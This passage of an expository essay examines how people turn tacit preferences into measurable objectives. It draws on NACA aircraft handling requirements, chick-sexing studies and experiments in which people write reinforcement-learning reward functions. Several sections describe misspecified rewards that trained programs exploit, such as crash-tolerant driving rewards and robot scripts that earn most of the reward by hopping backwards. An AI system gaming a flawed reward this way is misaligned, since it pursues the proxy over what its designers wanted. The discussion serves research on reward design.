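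Asking the first pilots which qualities an aircraft should have would not have settled the question. According to *Airplane Stability and Control* (Abzug and Larrabee, 2002), the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was so unstable that hardly anyone else could have flown it, but the brothers had taught themselves to fly on gliders. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* quotes the historian Charles Gibbs-Smith, who thought that pilots could not decide which qualities to build into a machine until they had experience controlling one. Early pilots were like a designer who can't choose between two bridges until someone has drawn them both.

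*What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (Vincenti, 1990) dates the American effort to write flying-quality requirements to 1918–1943. Edward Warner, an engineer who had helped with early flight measurements at Langley, took up the subject again in the 1930s as a consultant on the DC-4, a large four-engine airliner. He asked many airline pilots, engineers and researchers what they thought good flying qualities were and how to test for them. Their answers went into the DC-4's specification, and Warner asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which ran the Langley laboratory, to take the work further.

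Soulé (1940), in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, describes how NACA staff then rewrote the ideas from the survey as things that instruments could measure, such as the force on each control and its position, and the aircraft's speed, rotation and acceleration. Some of the instruments didn't exist yet. To measure how hard the pilot pushed on the rudder, the staff adapted a car-parts company's device for brake pedals. They fitted it to the right pedal only, so the pilot had to do every test of rudder force to the right.

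In 1937 they tested as much of the schedule as they could on a five-seat Stinson, which had only one engine and no trimming tabs on its ailerons or rudder. Soulé called most of the schedule's numerical limits unreliable because nobody had enough data on what counted as satisfactory.

### A requirement that pilots turned out not to need

One of those limits concerned a slow oscillation. If a pilot trims an aircraft for steady flight, pushes the stick forward and lets go, the aircraft will typically dive a little, speed up, climb, slow down and dive again. Phillips gives a rule of thumb that the length of each cycle in seconds is about a quarter of the aircraft's speed in miles per hour, or 30 seconds at 120 mph. The draft requirement was that each cycle last at least 40 seconds and that the swings shrink to a fifth of their original size within four cycles.

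The Stinson's cycles were too short at every speed up to 140 mph, but NACA had evidence that this was not a serious fault. For *Flight measurements of dynamic longitudinal stability of several airplanes* (Soulé, 1936), NACA compared measurements of the oscillation with pilots' reports on handling. The measurements did not correlate with how efficiently pilots could fly the aircraft, because the motion was so slow that its damping hardly mattered.

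Gilruth (1943), in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, therefore left the slow oscillation out of his requirements. He kept a strict requirement for a much quicker oscillation, which gusts could set off, making flights in rough air unpleasant. He also did not require aircraft to resist drifting into a spiral when the controls were released, because lacking this stability had not made them harder to fly, and designing for it interfered with qualities that pilots needed.

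If a designer had put the original list into a reward function, an optimiser would have searched for ways to lengthen and damp the slow oscillation, perhaps worsening something pilots cared about. Experienced people had proposed this requirement and it sounded reasonable. The engineers discovered it was unnecessary only when they compared it with pilots' verdicts on real aircraft.

### Pounds per g and the angle of a wing tip

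Robert Gilruth, who later directed NASA's centre for human spaceflight, had joined the work at Langley in the late 1930s. By 1941 his group had made complete measurements of 16 aircraft of many types, lent by the Army and private companies. They compared the measurements with pilots' opinions to see which quantities separated good handling from bad. Some of the resulting requirements were:

| What the pilot needs | What the engineers measured | Requirement |
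|---|---|---|
| Tight turns without exhausting effort | Extra pull on the stick per g of acceleration | Below 6 pounds for fighters and other light types, below 50 for transports and heavy bombers |
| Protection from overloading the wings by accident | Steady pull needed to reach the greatest load the structure allows | At least 30 pounds |
| A sense of how hard the aircraft is turning | Stick movement between low lift and maximum lift, in highly manoeuvrable aircraft | At least 4 inches |
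| Enough power to roll | Angle of the path that the wing tip traces | At least 0.07 |
| A nose that doesn't swing too far in a roll | Sideways slip at full aileron, with the rudder locked | At most 20 degrees |

The pull per g shows how two wishes became a range of numbers. In level flight, the wings support the aircraft's weight, which is a load of 1 g. In a tight turn they have to support several times that, and the pilot feels several times heavier. Pilots of fighters complained that the stick was heavy if each additional g took more than 6 pounds of pull. But if the stick is too light, a pilot can break the aircraft by pulling a little too hard. Suppose the structure can safely take 9 g. Reaching that from level flight means adding 8 g, and if this has to take at least 30 pounds, the pull must be at least

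30 / 8 = 3.75 pounds per g

The designer of such a fighter therefore has to aim for about 4 to 6 pounds per g. This range turned the experts' vague-sounding "light but not too light" into a target that a designer could calculate and a test pilot could check.

The requirement for rolling is more surprising. A pilot rolls an aircraft with the ailerons, the hinged flaps near the wing tips. One might expect pilots to judge them by how fast the aircraft rolls, but in *Lateral Control Required for Satisfactory Flying Qualities*, Gilruth and Turner (1941) found that the best match to pilots' opinions was

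p·b / 2V

where p is the rate of roll in radians per second, b is the wingspan and V is the forward speed. As the aircraft rolls and flies forward, each wing tip follows a corkscrew path, and for small values this ratio is the angle of the corkscrew in radians. Aircraft that couldn't reach 0.07 were always unsatisfactory to pilots, and the figure held for fighters, transports, trainers and bombers.

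For example, a fighter with a 40-foot wingspan at 200 feet per second (136 mph) needs to roll at

p = 0.07 × 2 × 200 / 40 = 0.7 radians per second

or about 40 degrees per second. A bomber with a 100-foot wingspan at the same speed needs only 16. If the engineers had asked pilots for a minimum rate of roll, they would probably have got a different number for each type of aircraft and might have concluded that pilots had no common standard.

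A pilot probably wouldn't have said that he cared about the angle of a corkscrew. Gilruth and White (1941), in *Analysis and Prediction of Longitudinal Stability of Airplanes*, did something similar for pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. From measurements of 15 aircraft, they found that the stability that pilots appreciated corresponded most closely to how far the elevator (the control surface on the tail) has to move for each degree of change in the wing's angle to the air. In both cases, engineers with a theory of flight found the quantity that matched the pilots' judgements.

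Some of the numbers came from the limits of the human body. A landing could require no more than 35 pounds of force on a stick or 50 on a wheel, which was 80% of what a pilot could apply with one hand. Others went against the engineers' expectations. A limit of 20 degrees of slip seemed surprisingly high to Gilruth, but too many satisfactory aircraft came close to it for him to set a stricter one.

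### What the requirements left out

Gilruth's report is one of the best examples of people making a tacit standard explicit. However, the engineers chose their measures and limits using the same aircraft that the pilots had judged. With about 20 aircraft and many quantities to try, some formula might separate the good aircraft from the bad by chance. The theory behind the measures and the variety of aircraft make this less likely, but predicting pilots' opinions of new aircraft would be a stronger test.

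The requirements are also mostly pass marks. They rule out 0.05 as too little for the corkscrew angle, but don't specify how much better 0.10 is than 0.08, or whether a designer should accept a heavier stick to get the higher value. Gilruth wrote that the requirements went as far towards ideal characteristics as design methods of the time would permit. A designer could use them to reject bad aircraft, then choose among the rest by speed, range or cost. An optimiser could likewise use them as limits on its search, but they don't give it a score for handling. Experts can supply a pass mark more easily than they can specify how much of one quality to trade for another, and for many qualities a pass mark may be all the designer needs.

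Some of the report's pass marks had no numbers. Gilruth required an "unmistakable" warning before an aircraft stalls, which happens when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The warning could be shaking, a heavier pull on the stick or the gradual start of instability, but he gave no figure for how much of any of these was enough. He also wrote that nobody could yet set a limit on how far short of its neutral position a control could stop when the pilot let go of it.

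Some of these gaps have lasted. Bromfield and Gratton pointed out in 2010 that American and European rules for light aircraft still required only a "perceptible" change in stick force with speed and left the final decision to the test pilot.

Engineers had to revise existing numerical standards as aircraft and their roles changed. *A Pilot Opinion Study of Lateral Control Requirements for Fighter-Type Aircraft* used flight tests and a moving simulator to produce a new standard for rolling, with two numbers instead of one: how strongly the controls could accelerate the roll, and how quickly the roll settled to a steady rate. A later American military specification had a companion volume, *Background Information and User Guide*, to explain the data and arguments behind its requirements. Its compilers had reviewed the literature and held many meetings with almost every organisation concerned.

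### The Cooper-Harper scale

Test pilots also went on giving ratings. In 1969 George Cooper, a NASA test pilot, and Robert Harper, an engineer at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published a scale that is still the usual way to record a pilot's opinion of how an aircraft handles. The pilot flies a particular task, such as landing in a crosswind, and then answers whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can perform the task adequately with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a group of ratings, from which the pilot picks one. The full scale runs from 1, for excellent, to 10, for an aircraft that the pilot can't keep under control.

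The scale gives every aircraft a number, so in one sense it is closer to a reward function than Gilruth's requirements are. But a pilot assigns that number after a flight. A designer can't work it out from a drawing or use it to tell which part of the aircraft to change. Harper and Cooper (1984) explained in their lecture *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation* that engineers and pilots often judge different systems. An engineer can measure the response of the aircraft alone, while a pilot rates the aircraft and pilot working together on a task. The same aircraft can therefore deserve a 2 for cruising and a 7 for landing on a ship.

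*Hands, Mind, and Heart*, an article from the amateur aircraft builders' association EAA, makes a similar distinction. Test pilots usually document stability and control with numbers, such as how long a full roll takes, and handling with adjectives and adverbs. The article also warns that pilots' opinions can vary widely on tasks such as following the runway centre line after landing.

The fixed questions are a modest form of elicitation that helps with this. Every pilot has to consider performance, workload and the need for improvement, in the same order and for the same task, so two pilots who disagree can at least find which question they answered differently. Engineers can then look for measurable quantities that predict the ratings, as Gilruth did with less structured opinions, or have a machine search for them.

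### Telling male chicks from female

The best-known case of an unexplained skill turning out to be explainable is sorting chicks by sex. Hatcheries want to do this a day after the chicks hatch, when males and females look almost identical. Professionals can sort around 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each chick's underside for less than half a second. The skill traditionally took years to learn, and philosophers like to cite it as something experts can do but not explain.

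In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed and observed a man who had sorted about 55 million chicks by sex over 50 years. From this they wrote short instructions on where to find a tiny bump and how its shape differs between the sexes (roughly, rounded in males and flat or hollow in females). People with no experience sorted photographs with about 60% accuracy before reading the instructions and about 84% afterwards; guessing would give 50%. Professionals scored about 72% on the same photographs.

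The novices had not become professionals. The photographs included many unusual and difficult examples, and a professional at work has to expose the bump on a live chick quickly without hurting it. But the instructions also changed which pictures the novices found hard. Before reading them, the novices made quite different mistakes from the professionals, and afterwards they mostly struggled with the same pictures. This suggests the instructions had captured much of what the professionals were looking at.

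Sorting chicks, like accident rates, is a matter of fact rather than preference, because everyone agrees on what a male chick is. The study therefore can't show that people can describe their goals. It does show that a skill can seem inexpressible for decades even though much of it fits in a few sentences. This is what we would expect if, as Collins claims, the different kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike.

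### What made these efforts succeed

The pilots and the chick sorter had help with the final description from someone who watched or measured what they did, proposed an explanation and checked it against cases. This method suits people who judge well but explain badly, because it relies mostly on their judgements. But these successes don't show that an expert could write a good reward function alone.

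Having many cases made the checking possible. A pilot's complaint about one aircraft could have referred to the stick, the ailerons, the seat or the weather. Once pilots had judged 16 aircraft, engineers could look for what the bad ones had in common. The cases also have to vary enough that possible causes, such as heavy controls and slow rolling, don't always occur together.

Feedback was just as important. NACA's engineers could abandon the slow oscillation because they saw that it didn't match what pilots said. The highway engineers wrote their formulas without learning how well their earlier judgements had done or trying the formulas on roads they knew. The man who wrote 0.8 instead of 0.08 would surely have noticed if he had seen his formula's predictions, which were off by an average of 44 on a scale he meant to run from 0 to 32. Even a quick trial on five familiar roads would probably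 have revealed the mistake.

The aeronautical work also depended on instruments and on pilots who broadly agreed on what they preferred. A force gauge gives the same reading whoever holds the stick, but there is no such instrument for whether a chair looks "dependable". If half the pilots had preferred a heavy stick and half a light one, engineers could not have set a single limit, however accurately they measured the force. They would have needed a separate standard for each group, or someone with the authority to choose between them.

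This work took money and time, and it was worth it partly because many designers could reuse the results. Once someone had found that the minimum corkscrew angle was 0.07, a company designing a new trainer could start from that figure. But a small firm with a new kind of product is unlikely to build 16 prototypes to find out what its customers mean by "easy to use".

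## Experiments in which people write reward functions

People read Gilruth's requirements, so if an aircraft had met every limit and still been unpleasant to fly, a test pilot would have complained and someone would have looked for the missing requirement. A program that maximises a reward function provides no such check, so the most demanding test of a description is to give it to a program and look at the result. Researchers in reinforcement learning have run most of these tests. Their participants wrote reward functions for driving cars, moving suitcases and landing spacecraft in simulation, not for designing products, but they also had to express what they wanted as numbers.

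### How a program uses a reward

The bracket formula scores a finished design once. In reinforcement learning, a program acts step by step, and the reward function gives it a number after every step. The program searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that makes the total as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is

G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ...

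where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Because rewards add up, numbers that look sensible for a single step can produce odd behavior over many steps. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and 1 point for every step on which it holds the parcel undamaged. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, holding the parcel forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100 points, so the best policy is never to deliver it. If γ is 0.9, holding it forever is worth only 10 points, so the best policy is to deliver it at once. Whoever wrote this function probably believed, correctly, that an undamaged parcel was good and a delivered one much better.

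Engineers also use rewards to guide learning. A program that earns points only for delivering a parcel may take a very long time to earn any, so engineers often add points for progress, such as moving towards the right door. This is called reward shaping. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but engineers often just add whatever seems helpful. The reward function then mixes a description of the goal with hints about how to reach it, and either part may contain mistakes.

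### Driving rewards that favoured a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely, with help from the papers' authors. Eight of the ten teams explained how they arrived at their reward functions, and all eight used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of attributes, trained a program on it, watched the program drive, and adjusted the weights or attributes until the driving was satisfactory.

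Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to work out the total reward for a trip. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total reward.

To examine the other two, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each function would accept. Suppose a function gives 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the chance p of completing the trip satisfies

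10·p − 90·(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9, or nine completed trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 km. By this measure, none of the nine functions required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious function still favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

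The researchers surely knew that they disliked crashes. A possible defence of their low penalties is that a large penalty can teach an unskilled program not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also found that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as points for staying near the middle of the lane. They studied eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the goal. These reward functions were tools for training a program to drive, so they are weak evidence about whether their designers could have written down what they wanted from a drive.

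These experiments are better evidence against relying on trial and error to check a reward function. If a trained program happens not to crash while its designer is watching, the designer has no reason to notice that the crash penalty is far too small.

Knox and colleagues accept one use of trial and error besides shaping. Watching the program may change the designer's understanding of what they want, as learning about the toilets did for the train designer. The designer can then revise the reward function to match. It is hard to tell this apart from adjusting the numbers until one program behaves as intended.

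### Specialists with a goal they already knew

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 specialists in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function. It then describes an experiment in which 30 people all received the same simple goal.

In this task, called Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for it to be hungry on as few of its 200 steps as possible. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

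One correct reward function gives 1 point for every step on which the creature isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards, usually by adding a term for thirst.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, the correct policy scored highest under 83% of the submitted functions, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. The task required a function that worked for every layout, so 53% of participants failed.

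One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this function is to drink forever and never eat. The function looks reasonable because a creature that isn't thirsty can go and eat, but the creature earns more by staying at the water. Walking to the food earns at most 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points, if the creature doesn't get thirsty on the way. It then earns about 10 by eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while standing at the water and drinking earns up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time.

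Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues identify this way of choosing as the main cause of the faulty functions.

The participants had read the goal in plain words and could have copied it almost directly into the reward function, so their failures can't be due to a tacit goal, a forgotten objective or a misjudged exchange rate. They show that someone can know exactly what they want and still write a reward function for something else. Training might prevent many of these mistakes, since it takes a few minutes to explain that rewards add up, but Booth and colleagues didn't test that.

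Participants tried about four reward functions each, but trial and error did not prevent poor choices. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded function kept the creature fed for about 138,000 steps during training, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted function.

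In separate computer runs, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a program learned from them. The rankings with the discount factor γ at 0.99 and at 0.8 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). So a designer's report that a reward function worked applies only to the algorithm and settings used.

Most of the participants were students, including seven undergraduates, so "specialist" slightly overstates their expertise. They had an hour, and a bonus for the best results gave them a reason to look for functions that a program could learn from quickly. But the task had four numbers and a known answer, and a reward function for a product is unlikely to be so simple.

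### Showing designers where a reward fails

Many of the Hungry-Thirsty functions worked in one layout and failed in another, so designers might do better if someone showed them the difficult cases early. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program to do this for a simulated car merging into the left lane. The program treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, an approach called inverse reward design. It then finds other reward functions that fit this evidence and proposes a traffic situation that should help distinguish them.

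In a study by He and Dragan, fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution weighted six supplied attributes, such as speed and distance from other cars, and revised the weights over four rounds. Their final reward functions caused fewer faults, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the program chose the driving situations than when the situations were random or crowded. Crowded roads tended to repeat problems that the experts had already fixed. In one of the revealing situations, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

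Unlike the people in the Hungry-Thirsty study, these experts were describing their own idea of good driving. But He and Dragan had no independent record of what each expert wanted, so they counted faults from their own list of seven. The experts recognised some bad driving that the list missed. They gave especially poor ratings to several situations in which the car committed none of the seven faults, and in some of these it narrowly avoided a collision.

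### People without training in AI

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched a video of a simple task, such as a robot carrying a suitcase from one place to another, then described the behaviour as a goal and as a reward function. For the goal, they chose which of six or seven listed facts should be true at the end. For the reward function, they filled in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. The researchers counted a reward function as correct if a program that maximised it would behave as in the video.

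| | Main study | Clearer videos | Points for facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Answers of each kind | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct goals | 18% | 73% | 67% |
| Correct rewards | 47% | 67% | 67% |

The 18% for goals is surprisingly low. The most common mistake was to include a condition that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. No program can meet such a goal, because the robot cannot end up both holding the suitcase and having put it down. People were describing the procedure as well as the result. This habit does less harm in a reward function, which can give points for picking up the suitcase along the way.

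Rani and colleagues then added animations that showed when each fact stopped being true, and the share of correct goals rose to 73%. The share for rewards was 67%, a difference of one answer out of 15. In the other follow-up, people gave points only for facts, not actions, and did equally well with goals and rewards.

Rani and colleagues conclude that people without AI training specify rewards about as well as goals, although researchers had often assumed that goals were easier. In the main study, 87% of participants also found goals easier to specify, and participants took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 seconds to specify a reward.

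More than half of the reward functions in the main study and a third of those in each follow-up were wrong, although the researchers had supplied every relevant fact and shown people the right behaviour. The marking was also lenient in one respect, because it counted a reward function as correct even if other behaviours scored just as well as the right one. Even a table full of zeros would be correct, since every behaviour ties for best. In the main study, 9% of the reward functions counted as correct despite allowing ties, and excluding them lowers the share of correct ones from 47% to 38%.

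People were much better at reading a specification than at writing one. Another 15 participants saw a correct goal or reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. The doctors who could pick out charts of their own prescribing also found recognition easier than description. This suggests that a specialist or a program could draft a reward function and the person could check it.

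### Smaller problems and better feedback

Reward functions are harder to check when their consequences are less obvious. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of ready-made functions for Hungry-Thirsty and asked which would suit a domain expert better. When the practitioners had only the functions and the expert's ranking of 12 example runs, they chose the function that trained better programs 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. To choose well, they had to work out how rewards would add up over many steps, which Booth and colleagues' participants had neglected to do.

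Muslimani and colleagues' remedy is a number called the trajectory alignment coefficient. It compares the expert's ranking of some examples with the ranking that the reward function implies. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 a complete reversal. Suppose a person ranks a safe trip first, then staying parked, then a trip with a 10% chance of a crash, then a certain crash. A reward function that puts the risky trip above staying parked agrees on five of the six pairs and scores (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

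With the coefficient in view, the practitioners chose the better function 93% of the time. A chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. However, Muslimani and colleagues had calculated the "expert" ranking of the runs from the task's official score, so the coefficient showed participants which function agreed better with the right answer. With a real expert, the coefficient can be only as good as the expert's ranking, and someone has to spend time producing that ranking.

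In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a more realistic follow-up, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The researchers supplied eight attributes and 15 pairs of video clips, each pair marked with a researcher's preference. All 11 practitioners could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six could also see the coefficient.

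Programs trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible with that average only if one person's function worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient seems to help, but the groups are so small that the difference could shrink a lot in a larger study.

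The coefficient also saved little effort. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it, although they rated the workload 30% lower with it. Muslimani and colleagues considered this much adjustment too laborious and then had a program learn the reward from the preferences.

Another way to help is to divide the problem. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people recruited online use sliders to set reward weights, either for five environments together or for each one separately. A program then combined the separate reward functions into one. Across a grid task and a robot-arm task, with 90 people in total, working on each environment separately took 51% less time. It also led to 70% less regret, which is the true reward a robot misses by following the wrong function.

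The method helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the five attributes. When every environment contained all five, people had to balance them all each time and did no better than with the usual method. A bracket designer could do something similar by comparing designs that differ only in mass and cost, then designs that differ only in cost and fatigue life. But people in Ratner and colleagues' study could see the path the robot should take, whereas a designer usually has no correct design to look at.

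By 2026, language models could take over much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward function, trains a program on it and revises the function based on the results. After a few rounds, further revisions brought little improvement, probably because most only adjusted the weights in a weighted sum. A human designer who only adjusts weights would face the same limit, since no set of weights can make up for a missing attribute.

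The study also found faults in reward functions that came with the tests. In two tests, for walking and crawling, simple scripts that made a humanoid robot hop backwards or rock in place earned at least 75% of the available reward. Two of the researchers also rated videos of trained programs. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether the program had completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are very few, but the difference makes sense, because most task descriptions state the result without saying how the task should be done, and people may disagree about that when asked.

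### A procedure to replace trial and error

Knox, who led the driving study, has since helped develop an alternative. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a method that starts with a task described in ordinary language and is meant to let a non-expert turn it into a weighted sum like the bracket formula.

Following Keeney's method, the person first lists every objective they can think of and asks why each one matters. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are ways to save time, while "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. The person repeats the question until the remaining fundamental objectives cover the whole list. Shi and Knox tell people to list objectives exhaustively but offer no special help with objectives they forget.

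Each fundamental objective then needs a measurable attribute. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration for time, dollars for cost, a satisfaction score for passenger comfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for collisions. They assume that every objective has some set of measures that captures it. If an objective doesn't, they advise breaking it into more concrete parts or redefining it.

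This assumes much of what is in dispute. Someone who wants a chair to look dependable can redefine the objective until it is measurable, but may then have a different objective. Even the example of using peak acceleration to detect collisions is doubtful, because peak acceleration is high when a car brakes hard to avoid a child and low when it rolls slowly over a cyclist's foot. Shi and Knox recognise that an optimiser may exploit a proxy, and they recommend using several different proxies so that the easiest way to satisfy them all is to do what the person wants.

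By this stage the person may have more attributes than they can practically measure. Shi and Knox draw a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to the ones it affects. An attribute counts as covered if it is in the reward function, or if all of its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the set that covers everything the person cares about and takes the fewest resources to measure. It always finds the best set for a given diagram, but someone has to know the causes to draw the arrows correctly.

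Choosing causes over results can also go wrong in engineering. In a bracket, wall thickness affects both mass and fatigue life, and it is much easier to measure than fatigue life, so the algorithm could choose it to stand for both. But thicker walls are worth their extra mass only up to a point. A weighted sum can't express this, because it either rewards every extra millimetre or penalises every one, so an optimiser would make the walls as thick or as thin as it could.

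Shi and Knox assume that value is linear in the chosen attributes, partly because their method for finding weights depends on it. They note that designers can still capture nonlinear preferences by defining the attributes as curves. For example, a designer could replace thickness with a score that peaks at 6 mm. But then the designer has to know the shape of the curve before answering any questions about weights.

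To find the weights, a program generates two outcomes and the person chooses the one they prefer. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the program picks the next question to split the rest roughly in half. Suppose a designer values saving a kilogram at somewhere between $0 and $80. The first question is whether they would pay $40 to save a kilogram. If they say no, the next question is whether they would pay $20, and if they say yes to that, the next is whether they would pay $30. Six answers narrow the range to a width of $1.25. With more attributes, splitting the possible weights is harder, but the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes.

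This is the most promising part of the procedure, because the designer makes trades between particular outcomes and never has to state a weight. Fischer found that questions about such trades take the best account of an attribute's range.

However, the method assumes that the person's answers are consistent, and it can't detect when they aren't. Suppose the designer's true figure is $27.50, but they carelessly say yes to $40. The program will now search only between $40 and $80. The designer answers the next five questions correctly, saying no to $60, $50, $45, $42.50 and $41.25, and the program ends up with a figure between $40 and $41.25. None of the answers contradict each other. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that their method never asks "the same (preference) question twice", but the researchers who studied British judges repeated questions to check for consistency. Repeating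 a few questions would take little time and catch some of these mistakes.

Shi and Knox support the procedure with proofs and algorithms but report no experiment, so it is not yet known whether people can carry it out. Hungry-Thirsty and Lunar Lander would be poor tests because they supply the goal and the attributes, which the early steps of the procedure are meant to produce. In a better test, researchers would ask engineers to describe what they want from a product of their own, run an optimiser on the result, and see whether the engineers would choose the optimiser's design over one produced in the usual way.

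## What an optimiser does with a faulty objective

Suppose an engineer took that test with the pump bracket and made only one mistake, leaving out fatigue life. People leave out about half of the objectives they later call relevant. The engineer's full reward would score each bracket from 0 to 100 on lightness, cheapness and fatigue life, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The stated reward gives 2/3 to lightness and 1/3 to cheapness, so lightness still correctly counts twice as much as cheapness.

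| Bracket | Lightness | Cheapness | Fatigue life | Stated score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 40 | 83.3 | 66 |
| C | 98 | 95 | 2 | 97 | 59 |

If the optimiser's search is narrow and finds only A, the engineer gets a bracket worth 74. A wider search finds B, which scores higher but is worth less. An even wider search finds C, which is very light and very cheap but close to breaking.

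For any bracket in this example,

true value = 0.6 × stated score + 0.4 × fatigue life

Going from A to B raises the stated score by 13.3 points, a gain of 8, and reduces fatigue life by 40 points, a loss of 16. The search does harm whenever fatigue life falls by more than 1.5 points for each point added to the stated score.

Early in a search, an optimiser can often make the bracket lighter without weakening it, for example by removing metal from a corner that carries no load. Once that metal is gone, it can save more weight only by removing metal that carries load, so the further it searches, the more of its gains reduce fatigue life. If fatigue life were unrelated to weight and price, it would stay about average as the search widened and the true value would keep rising, though the optimiser would probably still miss the best bracket.

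The simplest repair is a constraint, such as rejecting any bracket that scores below 60 on fatigue life. Only A passes. The engineer needs only a pass mark for fatigue life, like the ones Gilruth set for aircraft, rather than a weight. But B would also pass if the mark were 30, and an optimiser with thousands of designs to choose from will tend to pick one that barely passes, because fatigue life above the mark doesn't improve the objective. The engineer should therefore set the mark at a level they would be content to get. Someone who has forgotten fatigue life won't set a mark for it unless a checklist or a safety standard supplies one.

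### When rough weights are good enough

In this example, getting the weights wrong does much less harm than leaving out an objective. If the engineer remembers all three objectives but weights them equally, the brackets score 73.3, 68.3 and 65, and the optimiser picks A, the best bracket. It picked the worst one when the engineer forgot an objective and weighted the other two in the correct proportions.

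In a 1979 paper, the American psychologist Robyn Dawes made a general case for what he called improper linear models, weighted sums whose weights nobody has fitted to the data. In tasks such as predicting students' grades, equal weights did nearly as well as the best possible ones. Even random weights with the right signs usually predicted at least as well as the experts.

This holds only if the formula includes the right attributes, and it depends on how those attributes are correlated. The table below gives the correlation between the bracket's true value and each of two faulty formulas, assuming that all three attributes vary equally and every pair is equally correlated.

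| Correlation between each pair of attributes | Equal weights | Fatigue life left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (they rise together) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| −0.4 (they trade off) | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Students with high test scores also tend to have good school grades, so Dawes's examples were mostly like the first row. The Colorado roads were too, because their attractive features tended to occur together. An optimiser makes a design problem more like the last row. It discards every design that another beats in every respect, so a remaining design that is better than another in one respect must be worse in some other.

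Crude weights can also lead to a worse choice when the search finds an extreme option. Suppose it finds a bracket that scores 100 for lightness, 100 for cheapness and 21 for fatigue life. With equal weights the bracket scores 73.7 and narrowly beats A, but its true value is only 68.4. Choosing it loses the engineer 5.6 points, compared with 15 from forgetting fatigue life.

### Designs that no weights select

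Sometimes the fault lies in adding the scores up. Suppose three brackets score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for lightness and strength. The first is very light but can hold almost no load, the second is strong but too heavy to lift, and the third is mediocre but usable. If lightness has a weight of w and strength has 1 − w, the brackets' total scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights gives the usable bracket the highest score.

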